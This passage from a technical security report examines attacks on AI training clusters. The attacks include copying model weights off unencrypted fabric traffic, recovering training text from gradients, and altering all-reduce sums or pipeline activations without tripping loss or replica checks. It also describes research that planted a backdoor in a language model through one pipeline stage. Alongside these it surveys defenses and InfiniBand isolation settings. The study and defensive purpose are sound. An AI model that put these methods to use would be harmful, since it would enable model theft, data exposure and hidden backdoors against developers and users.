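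Pipeline parallelism spreads the model further. With four stages, each node handles a quarter of the layers and receives about 33 GB of weights, so an observer would need to tap at least one node in each stage to collect all the weights.

In some other layouts, the weights don't cross the fabric during the forward pass. The table gives the amounts for the same 64 nodes, assuming gradients also take two bytes each.

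| Layout | Weights entering a node per forward pass | Gradients entering a node per update |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded over all nodes | 138 GB | 138 GB |
| The same, with tensor parallelism inside each node | 138 GB | 138 GB |
| The same, with four pipeline stages | 33 GB | 33 GB |
| Sharded only within each node | None | 276 GB |
| Plain data parallelism | None | 276 GB |
| Only the optimizer state and gradients sharded | None, but 138 GB after each update | 138 GB |

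When the job shards the weights only within each node, the GPUs gather them over NVLink, so the weights don't cross the network between nodes. Plain data parallelism also keeps the weights off the network, but it is unrealistic for a model this large because no single GPU could hold everything it needs for training. Sharding only the optimizer state and gradients still sends a full copy of the weights across the network after every update, because each rank updates its own part of the weights and then sends the result to the others.

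Outsiders usually cannot tell which row applies to a particular company's model. Avesani and colleagues list incomplete reporting of communication details as a gap in published accounts of training.

An observer who sees only gradients also needs a starting checkpoint, the learning rate at each step and the state of the optimizer to track the model's weights. Most language-model training uses an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight, so two weights with the same current gradient can move by different amounts. Older gradients count for less and less in these averages, so someone who recorded many consecutive steps could probably estimate the averages. The starting weights are harder to obtain, unless the company began from a public model. However, PyTorch's standard tool for data parallelism copies rank 0's weights to the other ranks when a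 job starts, so an observer present at a restart might get the checkpoint from the fabric.

### Capturing, storing and removing a copy

To steal a model, an attacker who reads the weights off a cable must also store them and get them out of the building.

To capture a full copy of the weights in the 64-node example, the attacker needs the traffic from all eight of a node's ports, which in many clusters lead to different switches. A compromised switch also needs a spare link about as fast as the original to send out the copied traffic, which runs at hundreds of gigabits per second. Repetition makes the capture easier, because if the attacker misses some packets, the job will send a slightly newer version of the same weights seconds later.

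The attacker then has to work out which bytes belong to which layer. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes a defense for deployed models, describes an earlier attack that rebuilt a neural network without loss from data on a server's PCIe bus. The attack worked partly because machine-learning software moves weights in a regular order. Training traffic is also regular, so the same approach would probably work on a network fabric, but the experiment did not test this.

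A single copy of the weights takes up 140 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Tracking the weights by recording gradients would take far more storage. At 140 GB per update, a run of 100,000 updates would produce 14 million GB. The attacker could avoid storing the gradients by applying each update as it arrived, but would need enough computing power nearby to keep up with the training job.

Sending 140 GB takes about 19 minutes over a 1 Gb/s internet connection, or about 31 hours at 10 Mb/s, a rate that might attract less attention. Reducing each weight to four bits, which often lowers quality only slightly, would cut the file to 35 GB and the slower transfer to under eight hours. But a training fabric normally has no direct route to the internet, so the attacker also needs a machine connected to another network, or someone to carry a drive out.

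An attacker who controls a training node can steal the weights by copying a checkpoint or reading GPU memory, which is easier than tapping the fabric. The lack of encryption on the fabric matters mainly because it lets someone who controls only switches or cables steal the weights too.

### Training weights compared with deployed weights

Jain and colleagues argue that weights are less exposed during training than after deployment, because they change constantly and stay on a few closely managed clusters, whereas companies copy a finished model to many rented machines and leave it in GPU memory for long periods. They give this as a reason for concentrating on deployed models, and leave defenses during training to future work. They don't measure how exposed training weights are.

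The constant change in the weights protects the model early in a run, when a stolen copy is worth little. Near the end, each update usually changes the weights only slightly, so a copy from the last few days could be almost as useful as the finished model. For the same reason, an attacker who had to combine pieces of the weights from neighboring steps might still get a working model.

A model can be more exposed to someone watching the network during training than during serving. Jain and colleagues explain that a serving system loads the weights into GPU memory once, at startup, and then only reads them there. A fully sharded training job sends the whole model across the fabric twice per step for weeks. Their comparison of the two phases is more convincing for the attackers they mainly consider, who read GPU memory or tap a server's internal bus.

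Close control of the cluster is a better argument, at least for a company that trains in its own buildings, because fewer sites mean fewer switches, cables and staff that could give an attacker access. It is weaker for customers who train on rented machines, because another company controls the switches. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, since the training job keeps sending updated weights to the software that generates answers.

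### Recovering text from gradients

The training data is a separate target. Each gradient comes from a particular batch of text, so it carries information about that text.

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed that this information could be enough to recover the original data. They computed the gradient that random "dummy" data would produce, then adjusted the data until its gradient matched the real one. With BERT, an early language model, they recovered three sentences almost word for word. They also recovered small images nearly pixel for pixel. Adding enough random noise to the gradients stopped the attack but cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%.

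Zhu and colleagues identified neighboring machines in a ring all-reduce as possible attackers. Most later work concerns federated learning, in which organizations or devices train on their own data and send updates to a shared server. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the attacker can intercept these updates and already knows the model's design and current weights. In a fully sharded training job, an in-path attacker could get the weights from the same traffic as the gradients.

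Matching gradients works less well for text than for images because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alternates between adjusting the tokens and searching for their order. The attack recovered up to 92.9% of the data from BERT-type models. It also worked despite dropout, a common training technique that disturbs the gradients by randomly switching off parts of the model.

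*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) instead tested candidate tokens directly. It recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, provided the batch contained few enough tokens. Two studies from 2026 extended this approach to harder conditions.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens. It builds many candidate sentences and picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacked a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, using passages of only 16 tokens. The table gives the overlap between the recovered and original text, where 100 is a perfect match.

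| Texts in the batch | TIGER, exact gradients | TIGER, slightly noisy gradients | SOMP, film reviews | DAGER, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 63.6 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 89.3 | 58.4 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 39.7 | 73.5 | 39.2 |
| 16 | Not tested | Not tested | 76.4 | 31.6 |

The TIGER scores count individual matching tokens. Li and Li label some of the film-review scores as one measure in their main results and another in their appendix, so these scores are best compared with each other, not with TIGER's.

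Rounding gradients does not reliably prevent these attacks. Training jobs often send gradients in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Using BF16 reduced TIGER's score on batches of four from 99.1 to 94.5 and DAGER's to zero. The attacks can also run on inexpensive hardware. Li and Li needed 11 to 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a batch of 16 film reviews, although that test used the much smaller GPT-2.

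### Why large batches hide the text

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length, the model's hidden dimension, is typically several thousand. The gradient for certain weight matrices is a sum with one term for each token in the batch, and each term points in the direction of its token's list. DAGER and TIGER use this structure to check whether a token was in the batch.

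If the hidden dimension is three and the batch has two tokens, the gradient reveals a plane that contains both. A token that was not in the batch will almost certainly lie off this plane, so the attacker can reject it. If the batch has three tokens in independent directions, they span the whole space, and the attacker cannot reject any token in the vocabulary.

This limit matters for large models. A model with 70 billion parameters might have a hidden dimension of about 8,000, and a single training sequence can contain about that many tokens. If each of 512 GPUs processes one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the combined gradient mixes about 4.2 million tokens, compared with 128 tokens in Kalikman and colleagues' largest test on Gemma.

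The limit isn't absolute, because Li and Li's method also makes use of the fluency of real text. They report recovering some meaningful text from batches of 128 film reviews, with models of 6 and 8 billion parameters. Those batches are still tiny by the standards of large-scale pretraining.

All-reduce gives the text only limited protection. Most of what crosses the ring is already a sum over several ranks, but an observer who sees both directions of a node's traffic can undo much of the summing by subtraction. In the earlier four-rank example, the second node received 3 for chunk A and sent out 10, so its own two ranks must have contributed 7. The same subtraction works for every chunk, apart from rounding errors, which matter more as the sums get larger. It would not work if the switches did the adding, because no node would then send out a running total.

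The main protection is therefore the number of tokens each node processes before it sends anything. In a large pretraining job, each node processes tens of thousands or more, so the studies so far offer little reason to expect that an observer could recover the text. A small fine-tuning job on medical records or customer messages is a more realistic target, because its batches may be small and its text private.

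Many small jobs use LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, so an observer gets less information. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER then works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank of these matrices, typically between 1 and 64. The paper's own attack avoids this limit, but the attacker must first give the victim a tampered model, so someone who only listens cannot use it.

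Activations may reveal more of the training text than gradients do. In pipeline parallelism, one stage sends the next a separate list of numbers for every token, with no averaging over the batch. In models that generate text, the list at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with the weights of the earlier layers could try possible first tokens until one produced the observed numbers, then move on to the second. A larger batch would not make this harder. Kalikman and colleagues rebuild text one position at a time in a similar way, from much less precise information. None of these studies tried the attack on pipeline traffic.

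### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Encrypting the data would stop all of these methods, but an observer could still learn a good deal about a training job from which machines communicate, when, and how much they send.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, built a tool that does this for a legitimate purpose. Cloud customers often hide the details of their jobs from the provider, which makes it difficult for the provider to find out why a job is slow. The tool uses only records of network flows, which contain the time, size and duration of each transfer, the addresses at both ends and the switches in between. It reconstructs the job in three steps:

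1. GPUs in different jobs don't communicate with each other, so the tool groups those that do. It then merges groups that use exactly the same servers, because tensor-parallel traffic inside a node never reaches the switches.
2. It separates pipeline from data parallelism. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are small and all the same size, while data-parallel transfers are large and vary in size.
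3. It finds the end of each training step from the pauses between bursts of data-parallel traffic.

The tool correctly identified 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every communicating pair correctly. Its reconstruction of another job's timeline was accurate to within 0.3%. Jiang and colleagues had been running the tool on a production platform since October 2024. However, they had a map of which GPUs were in which server, which an outside attacker might lack.

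The volume of traffic also reveals the size of the model. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that the parallel layout determines which GPUs communicate and the model's architecture determines how much they send. For standard GPT-type models, an engineer can calculate the traffic exactly without running the job, and an observer can reverse the calculation. In the 64-node example, an observer who counted 138 GB entering a node in each forward pass could work out that the weights take up 140 GB. That is 70 billion parameters at two bytes each or 140 billion at one byte, so the observer would still have to guess the number format.

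An observer at the switches would still miss the tensor-parallel traffic inside each node. *Rail-only* (2023) calculates that tensor parallelism accounts for over 75% of the data sent when training GPT models with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) showed in *NVBleed* that a program can detect when another program is using the same NVLink connections, because its own transfers slow down. They used this to tell apart 18 scientific and deep-learning applications, and found leakage between virtual machines on Google Cloud. Giving each job whole nodes would prevent this leakage, but encryption would not.

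Most evidence from encrypted traffic comes from settings other than training clusters. *FLARE* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper on a wireless network could infer the type of neural network that devices were training together, using only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. On a training fabric, encryption that combined all the traffic between two machines into one stream would hide the boundaries between transfers, which might cause errors in a tool like LLMPrism, but the pauses between training steps would remain visible. An operator could fill those pauses with dummy data, but much of it would compete with the training job for the same links.

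## What an attacker could change in a training run

An in-path attacker who can read unencrypted training traffic can also rewrite it. It is less clear what the attacker could achieve by changing the numbers, or whether the engineers would notice.

### Stopping a run, degrading the model and planting a behavior

An attacker's easiest aim is to stop or slow a run. Computers store NaN ("not a number") when a calculation has no valid result, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. One NaN in an all-reduce therefore reaches every rank and can halt training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao describe this danger in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). The packet injection and LoRDMA attacks described earlier can also interrupt or slow a job, without changing any of its numbers. After a halt, the operator has to return to the last checkpoint and will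 probably suspect faulty hardware first.

An attacker might instead let the run finish but make the model worse. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and can go back to an earlier checkpoint if the loss jumps. The attacker therefore has to keep the damage too small or too gradual for them to act on.

Planting a backdoor is the hardest change for an attacker to make. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then behaves as the attacker chose. Random changes can ruin a run, but to plant a backdoor the attacker must know which weights to change and in which direction.

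As with stealing a model, someone who can run code on a training node can pursue all three aims more directly, by editing the weights or a checkpoint.

### A tampered all-reduce on four ranks

Suppose ranks 0 to 3 have computed gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the same weight. As the ranks add them up around the ring, the running total goes from 1 to 3, then 6, then 12. Every rank receives the 12, divides it by 4 and uses the average, 3. As before, ranks 1 and 2 are on different nodes, and the attacker controls a switch between them.

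Rank 1 sends its running total, 3, to rank 2. If the switch adds 4 to that total, rank 2 receives 7, adds its own 3 and passes on 10. Rank 3 adds 6 to get 16, which the ranks then share as the final total. Every rank calculates an average of 4 and makes the same wrong change to the weight. Their copies of the model stay identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the tampering.

The same link later carries the finished total, when rank 1 passes the 12 on to rank 2. If the switch adds 4 at that point, only rank 2 gets 16, because it is the last to receive the total. Its copy of the model then differs from the others, which comparing the copies can reveal.

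| Where the switch adds 4 | Average on rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rank 1 to rank 2, during the adding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rank 3 to rank 0, while sharing the total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank 1 to rank 2, while sharing the total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Engineers already compare replicas to find faulty hardware. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes strange errors in large training runs at the AI company Adept. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, it recommends making training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give exactly the same outputs, and comparing checksums of the weights and optimizer state across replicas. This comparison misses an error that enters a gradient before the ranks combine their gradients, because every replica then receives the same wrong sum. It would miss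 a change made during the addition for the same reason.

An attacker on this one link could change most of the gradient without making the replicas differ. The four chunks start at different ranks, and three of them cross from rank 1 to rank 2 before their totals are complete. With p ranks in the ring, the attacker could change (p − 1)/p of the gradient this way. But if a node spreads its traffic over eight ports, an attacker at one port can reach only about an eighth of the gradient.

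The switch had to add 4 to move the average by 1, because there are four ranks. With 1,000 ranks it would have to add 1,000, but a plain all-reduce does not reject values for being too large. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) cites earlier work showing that no linear method of combining gradients, including averaging, can withstand even one malicious worker. Changing a value on a link during the summation has the same effect on the total as a false gradient from the rank before that link.

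In fully sharded training, each weight may have only one permanent copy, on the rank responsible for it. If an attacker changes the summed gradient, that copy is altered, and there is no other to compare it with. Changing the weights as the ranks gather them has a more limited effect, because it alters only temporary copies that the receiving ranks discard after use. Any gradients the ranks compute from those copies will still be wrong.

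### What gradient clipping limits

Most large training jobs use gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model. The software calculates the length of the whole gradient vector, called its norm. If the norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the software scales down every number in the gradient by the same factor so that the norm equals the limit.

Suppose a model has two weights and the correct gradient is (3, 4). Its norm is 5, so clipping the norm to 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an attacker changes the 4 to −400, the norm becomes about 400, and clipping gives roughly (0.01, −1). The clipped gradient still has a norm of 1, but the update now moves the second weight in the wrong direction and barely changes the first. Clipping does not change an altered gradient whose norm is under the limit.

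Altenbernd and colleagues tested clipping by flipping bits in a GPU's calculations while it trained small language models. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient stalled the run. The optimizer divides each update by a running average based on squared gradients, and when this average became infinite, the updates fell to zero. With clipping, the loss spiked repeatedly but training continued.

In the experiments, clipping itself also caused harm in one case. If the gradient's norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by 1 divided by infinity, which is zero. The optimizer then updates the weights using only information stored from earlier gradients. In a job with thousands of GPUs, one enormous value could waste every GPU's work for that step, although the experiments used a single GPU.

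### Hardware errors that go unnoticed

A defective chip sometimes gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. These errors are evidence of which changes people miss when nobody is trying to hide them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to such errors during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

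Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that a cloud provider had taken out of service for this kind of fault. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, in a setup where any difference had to come from the fault. The largest gradient error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. During pretraining, the loss on the faulty nodes was nearly identical to that on the healthy ones, although their weights drifted apart.

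They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on question-answering tasks. Most models from faulty nodes were about as accurate as those from healthy nodes, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had come in a different order. But one model scored zero on a task because its loss had spiked near the end of training. Spikes in the middle of other runs did little lasting harm, as the models had time to recover.

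The loss is therefore not a reliable way to detect small changes. Most of these changes were also harmless, probably because hardware faults don't push the weights toward any particular goal. An attacker could deliberately make changes too small to notice in the loss, but this study doesn't show how much damage they would do.

The effect also depends on which part of a number changes and how often. In the bit-flipping experiments, only changes to the exponent, which sets a number's scale, measurably worsened the model. After 1,000 steps, a 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step. Faults in one step out of a thousand had no measurable effect.

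In longer runs, Altenbernd and colleagues introduced a fault about once every 100 steps and kept it active for one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss of a model with 1.3 billion parameters was 3.34 instead of 3.26. Across the three model sizes they tested, the faults did about as much damage as losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training. An attacker might do similar damage by interfering occasionally, although the researchers chose these faults for their strong effect.

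The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the forward pass, lasting deviations came from faults in calculating queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token. In the backward pass, the effect depended mostly on the gradients' exponents.

These studies are about faulty processors rather than networks. Ma and colleagues assumed that transfers between nodes were error-free, partly because networks use parity checks or error-correcting codes. Like checksums, these codes don't stop deliberate changes. Tools for finding silent corruption also tend to look for bad chips. For example, Hardware Sentinel, described by Meta (2025), attributes anomalies to particular processor cores. If a switch changed the data, all the processors could still pass their tests.

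### Small changes that pass robust averaging

Most research on deliberate corruption concerns malicious workers, often called Byzantine workers, which take part in training but send false results. One defense is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of the workers' results with a rule that ignores or limits outliers.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can get past aggregation rules designed to resist outliers without sending any. Honest workers send slightly different values for each weight because they train on different data. The malicious workers estimate this spread from their own data, then all shift their values in the same direction while staying within that spread. Each value looks plausible, but together they pull the result away from the honest average.

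The experiments used 51 workers and small image classifiers. In the sabotage test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, malicious workers made up about 20% of the total and shifted every value by one standard deviation. In the backdoor test, 12 workers tried to make the model give a chosen answer whenever a picture had a bright square in the corner. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6%.

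| How the server combined the results | Relative loss of accuracy from sabotage | Backdoor success | Accuracy on normal pictures with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean (drops values far from the median) | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum (uses the one worker closest to the others) | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan (combines Krum and trimmed mean) | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

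The plain average did best because the honest majority diluted the small changes. But with stronger settings on a simpler task, recognizing handwritten digits, the backdoor worked against it every time. An all-reduce normally computes a plain sum or average, so an attacker on the network could get a false value accepted even if it fell outside the normal spread, and would only have to avoid alarming the engineers.

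### Tampering between pipeline stages

With pipeline parallelism, an attacker could instead change the activations that one stage sends to the next. The receiving stage has no second copy to compare them with, and averaging doesn't dilute a false value, at least until the ranks combine their weight gradients.

In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, each split into stages across several GPUs. In some steps, a malicious stage reversed the sign of the activations it sent forward, or sent random noise backward instead of gradients. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

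In a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained on web text, reversing the activations in 70% of steps raised perplexity from 53 to 3,226, and reversing them in 30% of steps raised it to 989. But with scientific abstracts, the 30% attack lowered perplexity from 35 to 29, so the attacked model looked better than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted, or learned their training text too closely. The results at 30% are therefore weak evidence, but those at 70% leave little doubt that frequent tampering can ruin a model.

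*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on a 0.6-billion-parameter model split among 128 workers. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, though not all of them attacked at once. Trusted "verifier" machines between the stages compared each message with a moving average of earlier ones and banned workers whose messages repeatedly deviated too far from it. The table gives the final loss, which was about 3.82 without an attack.

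| What malicious workers sent | False activations, no verifiers | False activations, with verifiers | False gradients, no verifiers | False gradients, with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Real values with 10% of signs flipped | 4.62 | 3.82 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Noise similar to the real values | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

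The old values are especially relevant to network attacks because an in-path attacker could replay recorded traffic without understanding the model. In this experiment, old values were enough to ruin the run.

The verifiers missed every attack that flipped the signs of gradients, but these attacks raised the loss by less than 0.2. In a test on a model with 4 billion parameters, the verifiers found about 69% of the malicious workers, and the loss was still within 0.05 of that of an unattacked run. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that changes small enough to escape detection do little harm. Their results support this for the loss, but a backdoor can be harmful and leave the loss almost unchanged. The method doesn't cover tampering during the all-reduce.

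### Planting a backdoor through one stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first backdoor planted through a single pipeline stage. They divided a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and gave the attacker the second, which handles neither the original text nor the model's answers. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

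Before the real fine-tuning, the attacker trained a copy of the public base model to answer dangerous requests that included a trigger word, changing only the weights in the second stage. The difference between the old and new weights gave the direction of the backdoor. During the real fine-tuning, the attacker added this difference to the stage's weights in small steps.

The finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests that included the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. The loss on held-out data barely changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training removed the backdoor.

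This is the strongest evidence here that someone with access to only part of a model can give it a chosen behavior. But the attacker in this case could edit the weights directly. A network attacker would usually have to make the same change through the gradients, and the optimizer rescales each gradient according to earlier ones. In fully sharded training, a network attacker could in principle read the new weights after each update and correct any error, though none of these experiments tried that.

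### How far the results apply to a network attacker

A malicious worker has access to its own part of the job, including the model's structure, some of the weights and often the data. A network attacker starts with only packets and would have to work out which bytes belong to which weights. Ersoy and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model and knows exactly how the participants have divided it. An outsider attacking a company's unreleased model would start without either, but might learn both by reading the traffic of a sharded job.

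Link speed also limits what an attacker can change. On a 400 Gb/s link, a full-size packet arrives roughly every 80 nanoseconds. A compromised switch might be able to replace values with zeros or noise at that rate, but giving each number its own planned change would be much harder, because the switch would need to store all the changes and look up the right one in time.

The tampering experiments also used small models. Baruch and colleagues' image classifier had about a million parameters, and the largest model in any of the experiments had 7 billion. None of the experiments altered packets on an InfiniBand or RoCE fabric.

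In other respects, a network attacker may be stronger than a malicious worker. Robust aggregation usually assumes that fewer than half of the workers are malicious, but one switch may carry traffic from many honest ranks. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls communication links and can move from one to another. It shows that the usual malicious worker is a special case, in which the attacker always controls the same links. Its defense is for devices that exchange whole models with their neighbors and filter out extreme values, so it would not fit directly into a ring all-reduce.

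The gaps in the evidence matter most for backdoors. An attacker can send zeros, noise or old data without knowing anything about the model, and this would probably disrupt a large job as it did small ones. It is still unknown whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a frontier model from a network switch.

### Robust aggregation, redundant computation and message authentication

Robust aggregation works only if some machine receives the workers' gradients separately and can compare them. In a ring all-reduce, each rank receives a running total that already mixes several gradients, so it cannot pick out a false one. Sending every gradient to one place would sacrifice much of the speed that led engineers to use the ring. *A Little Is Enough* gives another reason not to rely on robust aggregation alone.

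With redundant computation, several machines do the same work and compare answers. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that exactly correcting the errors of q malicious workers requires at least 2q + 1 workers on each piece of work, so tolerating even one triples the computation. Their method, Aspis, assigns overlapping groups of workers to each piece and looks for workers that disagree with too many others. A version designed to stop weaker attackers found all the malicious workers within about five steps. Both versions rely on a trusted central server.

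Repeating work only when something looks wrong takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues recomputed a step after any suspicious jump in the size of the updates. Monitoring for these jumps slowed training by about 1%, and recomputing brought the loss back to normal in all three models. This works for faults that come and go, but if an attacker made the same change to the repeated step, the two results would match and the software would accept a false result.

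Another compromise is to check a random fraction of the calculations. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) considers this for multi-party computation, where several parties train a model without revealing their data to each other. Some of these protocols keep the data secret but don't check that everyone follows the rules, so a participant can secretly scale, shift or erase gradients. The paper warns that random checks may miss these attacks, which might still work with far fewer changes. Protocols that check everything prevent all the attacks it describes.

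*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to solving the tampered all-reduce. Its method checks both the gradients that workers send and the way other workers combine them. The second check uses the fact that differences from a true average add up to zero. In the four-rank example, the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6 differ from their true average of 3 by −2, −1, 0 and 3, which add up to zero. If the ranks receive a false average of 4, the differences are −3, −2, −1 and 2, which add up to −4. If each rank announces its own difference, all of them will see that something is wrong.

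Real gradients have billions of numbers, so announcing every difference would be too slow. Instead, once the result is fixed, the workers choose a random direction, and each announces one number summarizing its difference along that direction. An attacker who doesn't know the direction in advance cannot tailor a false result to pass the check. The full method also limits outliers and has randomly chosen workers recompute other workers' gradients.

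When 7 of 16 workers were malicious, an image classifier recovered from every attack tested. Two workers at a time did the checking, which took an eighth of the computing power. A small language model, ALBERT-large, also recovered from the attacks tried on it. But this defense against dishonest workers still requires workers to sign their messages, because otherwise an attacker on the network could change the announced differences as well.

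Message authentication protects against a tampered link more directly. If rank 1 uses a secret key to compute a tag for its running total and sends the tag with the total, rank 2 will reject the altered 7. The attacker can still block traffic, but can no longer change the model unnoticed, as long as the tags also prevent replays of old gradients.

| Defense | Change on a link during the adding | Change while sharing the total | False gradient from a malicious rank |
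|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the replicas' weights | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Robust aggregation | Unsuited to a ring | Missed | Limited, but small coordinated changes can pass |
| Redundant computation | Caught only if the ranks also check the total | Caught only if the ranks also compare what they receive | Usually caught, at a high cost |
| Message authentication | Caught | Caught | Missed |

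Authentication does not protect against a malicious package inside the job, because the package's false gradients would carry valid tags. It is also insufficient when switches add up the gradients, as with NVIDIA's SHARP. The switches must be able to change the totals, and a tag from rank 1 does not verify a switch's addition. The operator must then either trust the switches or check their sums.

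## How operators divide and watch the training fabric

Cloud providers commonly advertise isolation between customers on their training fabrics, though some set it up badly. Operators watch their fabrics closely, but mostly for performance problems. This evidence suggests that writers on AI security are too broad when they claim, as they often do, that operators rarely segment or monitor training fabrics. No published survey seems to measure either practice, and the evidence consists mainly of cloud providers' descriptions of their own networks, one research firm's tests of rented clusters, and vendors' documentation. There is much less evidence about whether a company with its own cluster separates its jobs and users from each other.

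### How partition keys separate machines

Operators divide InfiniBand fabrics into partitions, and every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, 15 of the bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member. Full members can exchange packets with any member of the partition, but limited members can exchange them only with full members. The subnet manager gives each network card a table of permitted keys and can give the same table to the neighboring switch port. The card or switch drops any packet whose key doesn't match.

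Every fabric also has a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach all the devices. Even when each customer has a private partition, whether one customer's nodes can reach another's depends on how the operator has set up the default partition.

| Packet | Nodes are limited members of the default partition | Nodes are full members of the default partition |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, private partition | Delivered | Delivered |
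| A to C, A's private partition | Dropped | Dropped |
| A to C, default partition | Dropped | Delivered |
| A to the subnet manager, default partition | Delivered | Delivered |

Operators can easily end up with the unsafe setting. According to Oracle's documentation for database clusters, the subnet manager provides only the default partition unless someone adds others. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* state that its Unified Fabric Manager makes nodes full members of that partition by default. NVIDIA advises operators to change this to limited membership and give each customer a separate partition. If an operator creates the separate partitions but leaves the nodes as full members of the default one, different customers' nodes can still communicate through it.

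A partition key has only 32,768 possible values and travels unencrypted, so it isn't a secret. The protection comes from the switch, which can check a packet's key against a table for the port it arrived on. If a remote administrator on node C forges a packet with A's key, the first switch can drop it because that key isn't in the table for C's port. If the operator has not turned on this checking, the fabric relies on the network cards alone.

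Like other kinds of segmentation, partitions don't stop an in-path attacker, and most of the injection attacks described earlier would still work between machines in the same partition.

### What management keys protect

Partition checks don't apply to the packets that the subnet manager uses to configure devices. Without another safeguard, anyone with administrator access to a node could send such packets and change the fabric's settings. To prevent this, each device can have a 64-bit management key (M_Key) and reject configuration changes that don't include it. Guessing a random 64-bit key is impractical, but an attacker who gained control of a switch could presumably copy the key from the subnet manager's unencrypted packets as they passed through.

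Two settings can weaken this protection. At the lowest protection level, a device reveals its management key to anyone who requests its port information. The second setting is the key's lease period. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the subnet manager, and if it gets no response before the lease runs out, it stops requiring the key. This lets a replacement manager take over after a failure, but an attacker might exploit it by disabling the real manager. Setting the lease to zero makes the protection permanent.

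The network card's firmware can also block the server from sending any subnet management packets. NVIDIA calls this an SMP firewall. Other keys restrict takeovers by a second subnet manager, changes to the manager's records, and configuration of SHARP.

The subnet manager identifies the devices it configures by 64-bit hardware numbers called GUIDs. Oracle, which rents out bare servers with full administrator access, found that an administrator could change a card's GUID, although an NVIDIA post about InfiniBand security describes GUIDs as "hard-coded" and spoofing as "nearly impossible". If two devices have the same GUID, the subnet manager may disable both, so an attacker who copied a victim's GUID could at least disconnect the victim.

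Oracle's account is more convincing because it concerns the access a cloud customer actually has. NVIDIA's longer guide also acknowledges the risk and recommends giving the subnet manager a file that lists which device should be at the end of each cable. Oracle builds this file from device GUIDs it collects in the factory. If a known GUID appears at the wrong switch port, the subnet manager disables only that port.

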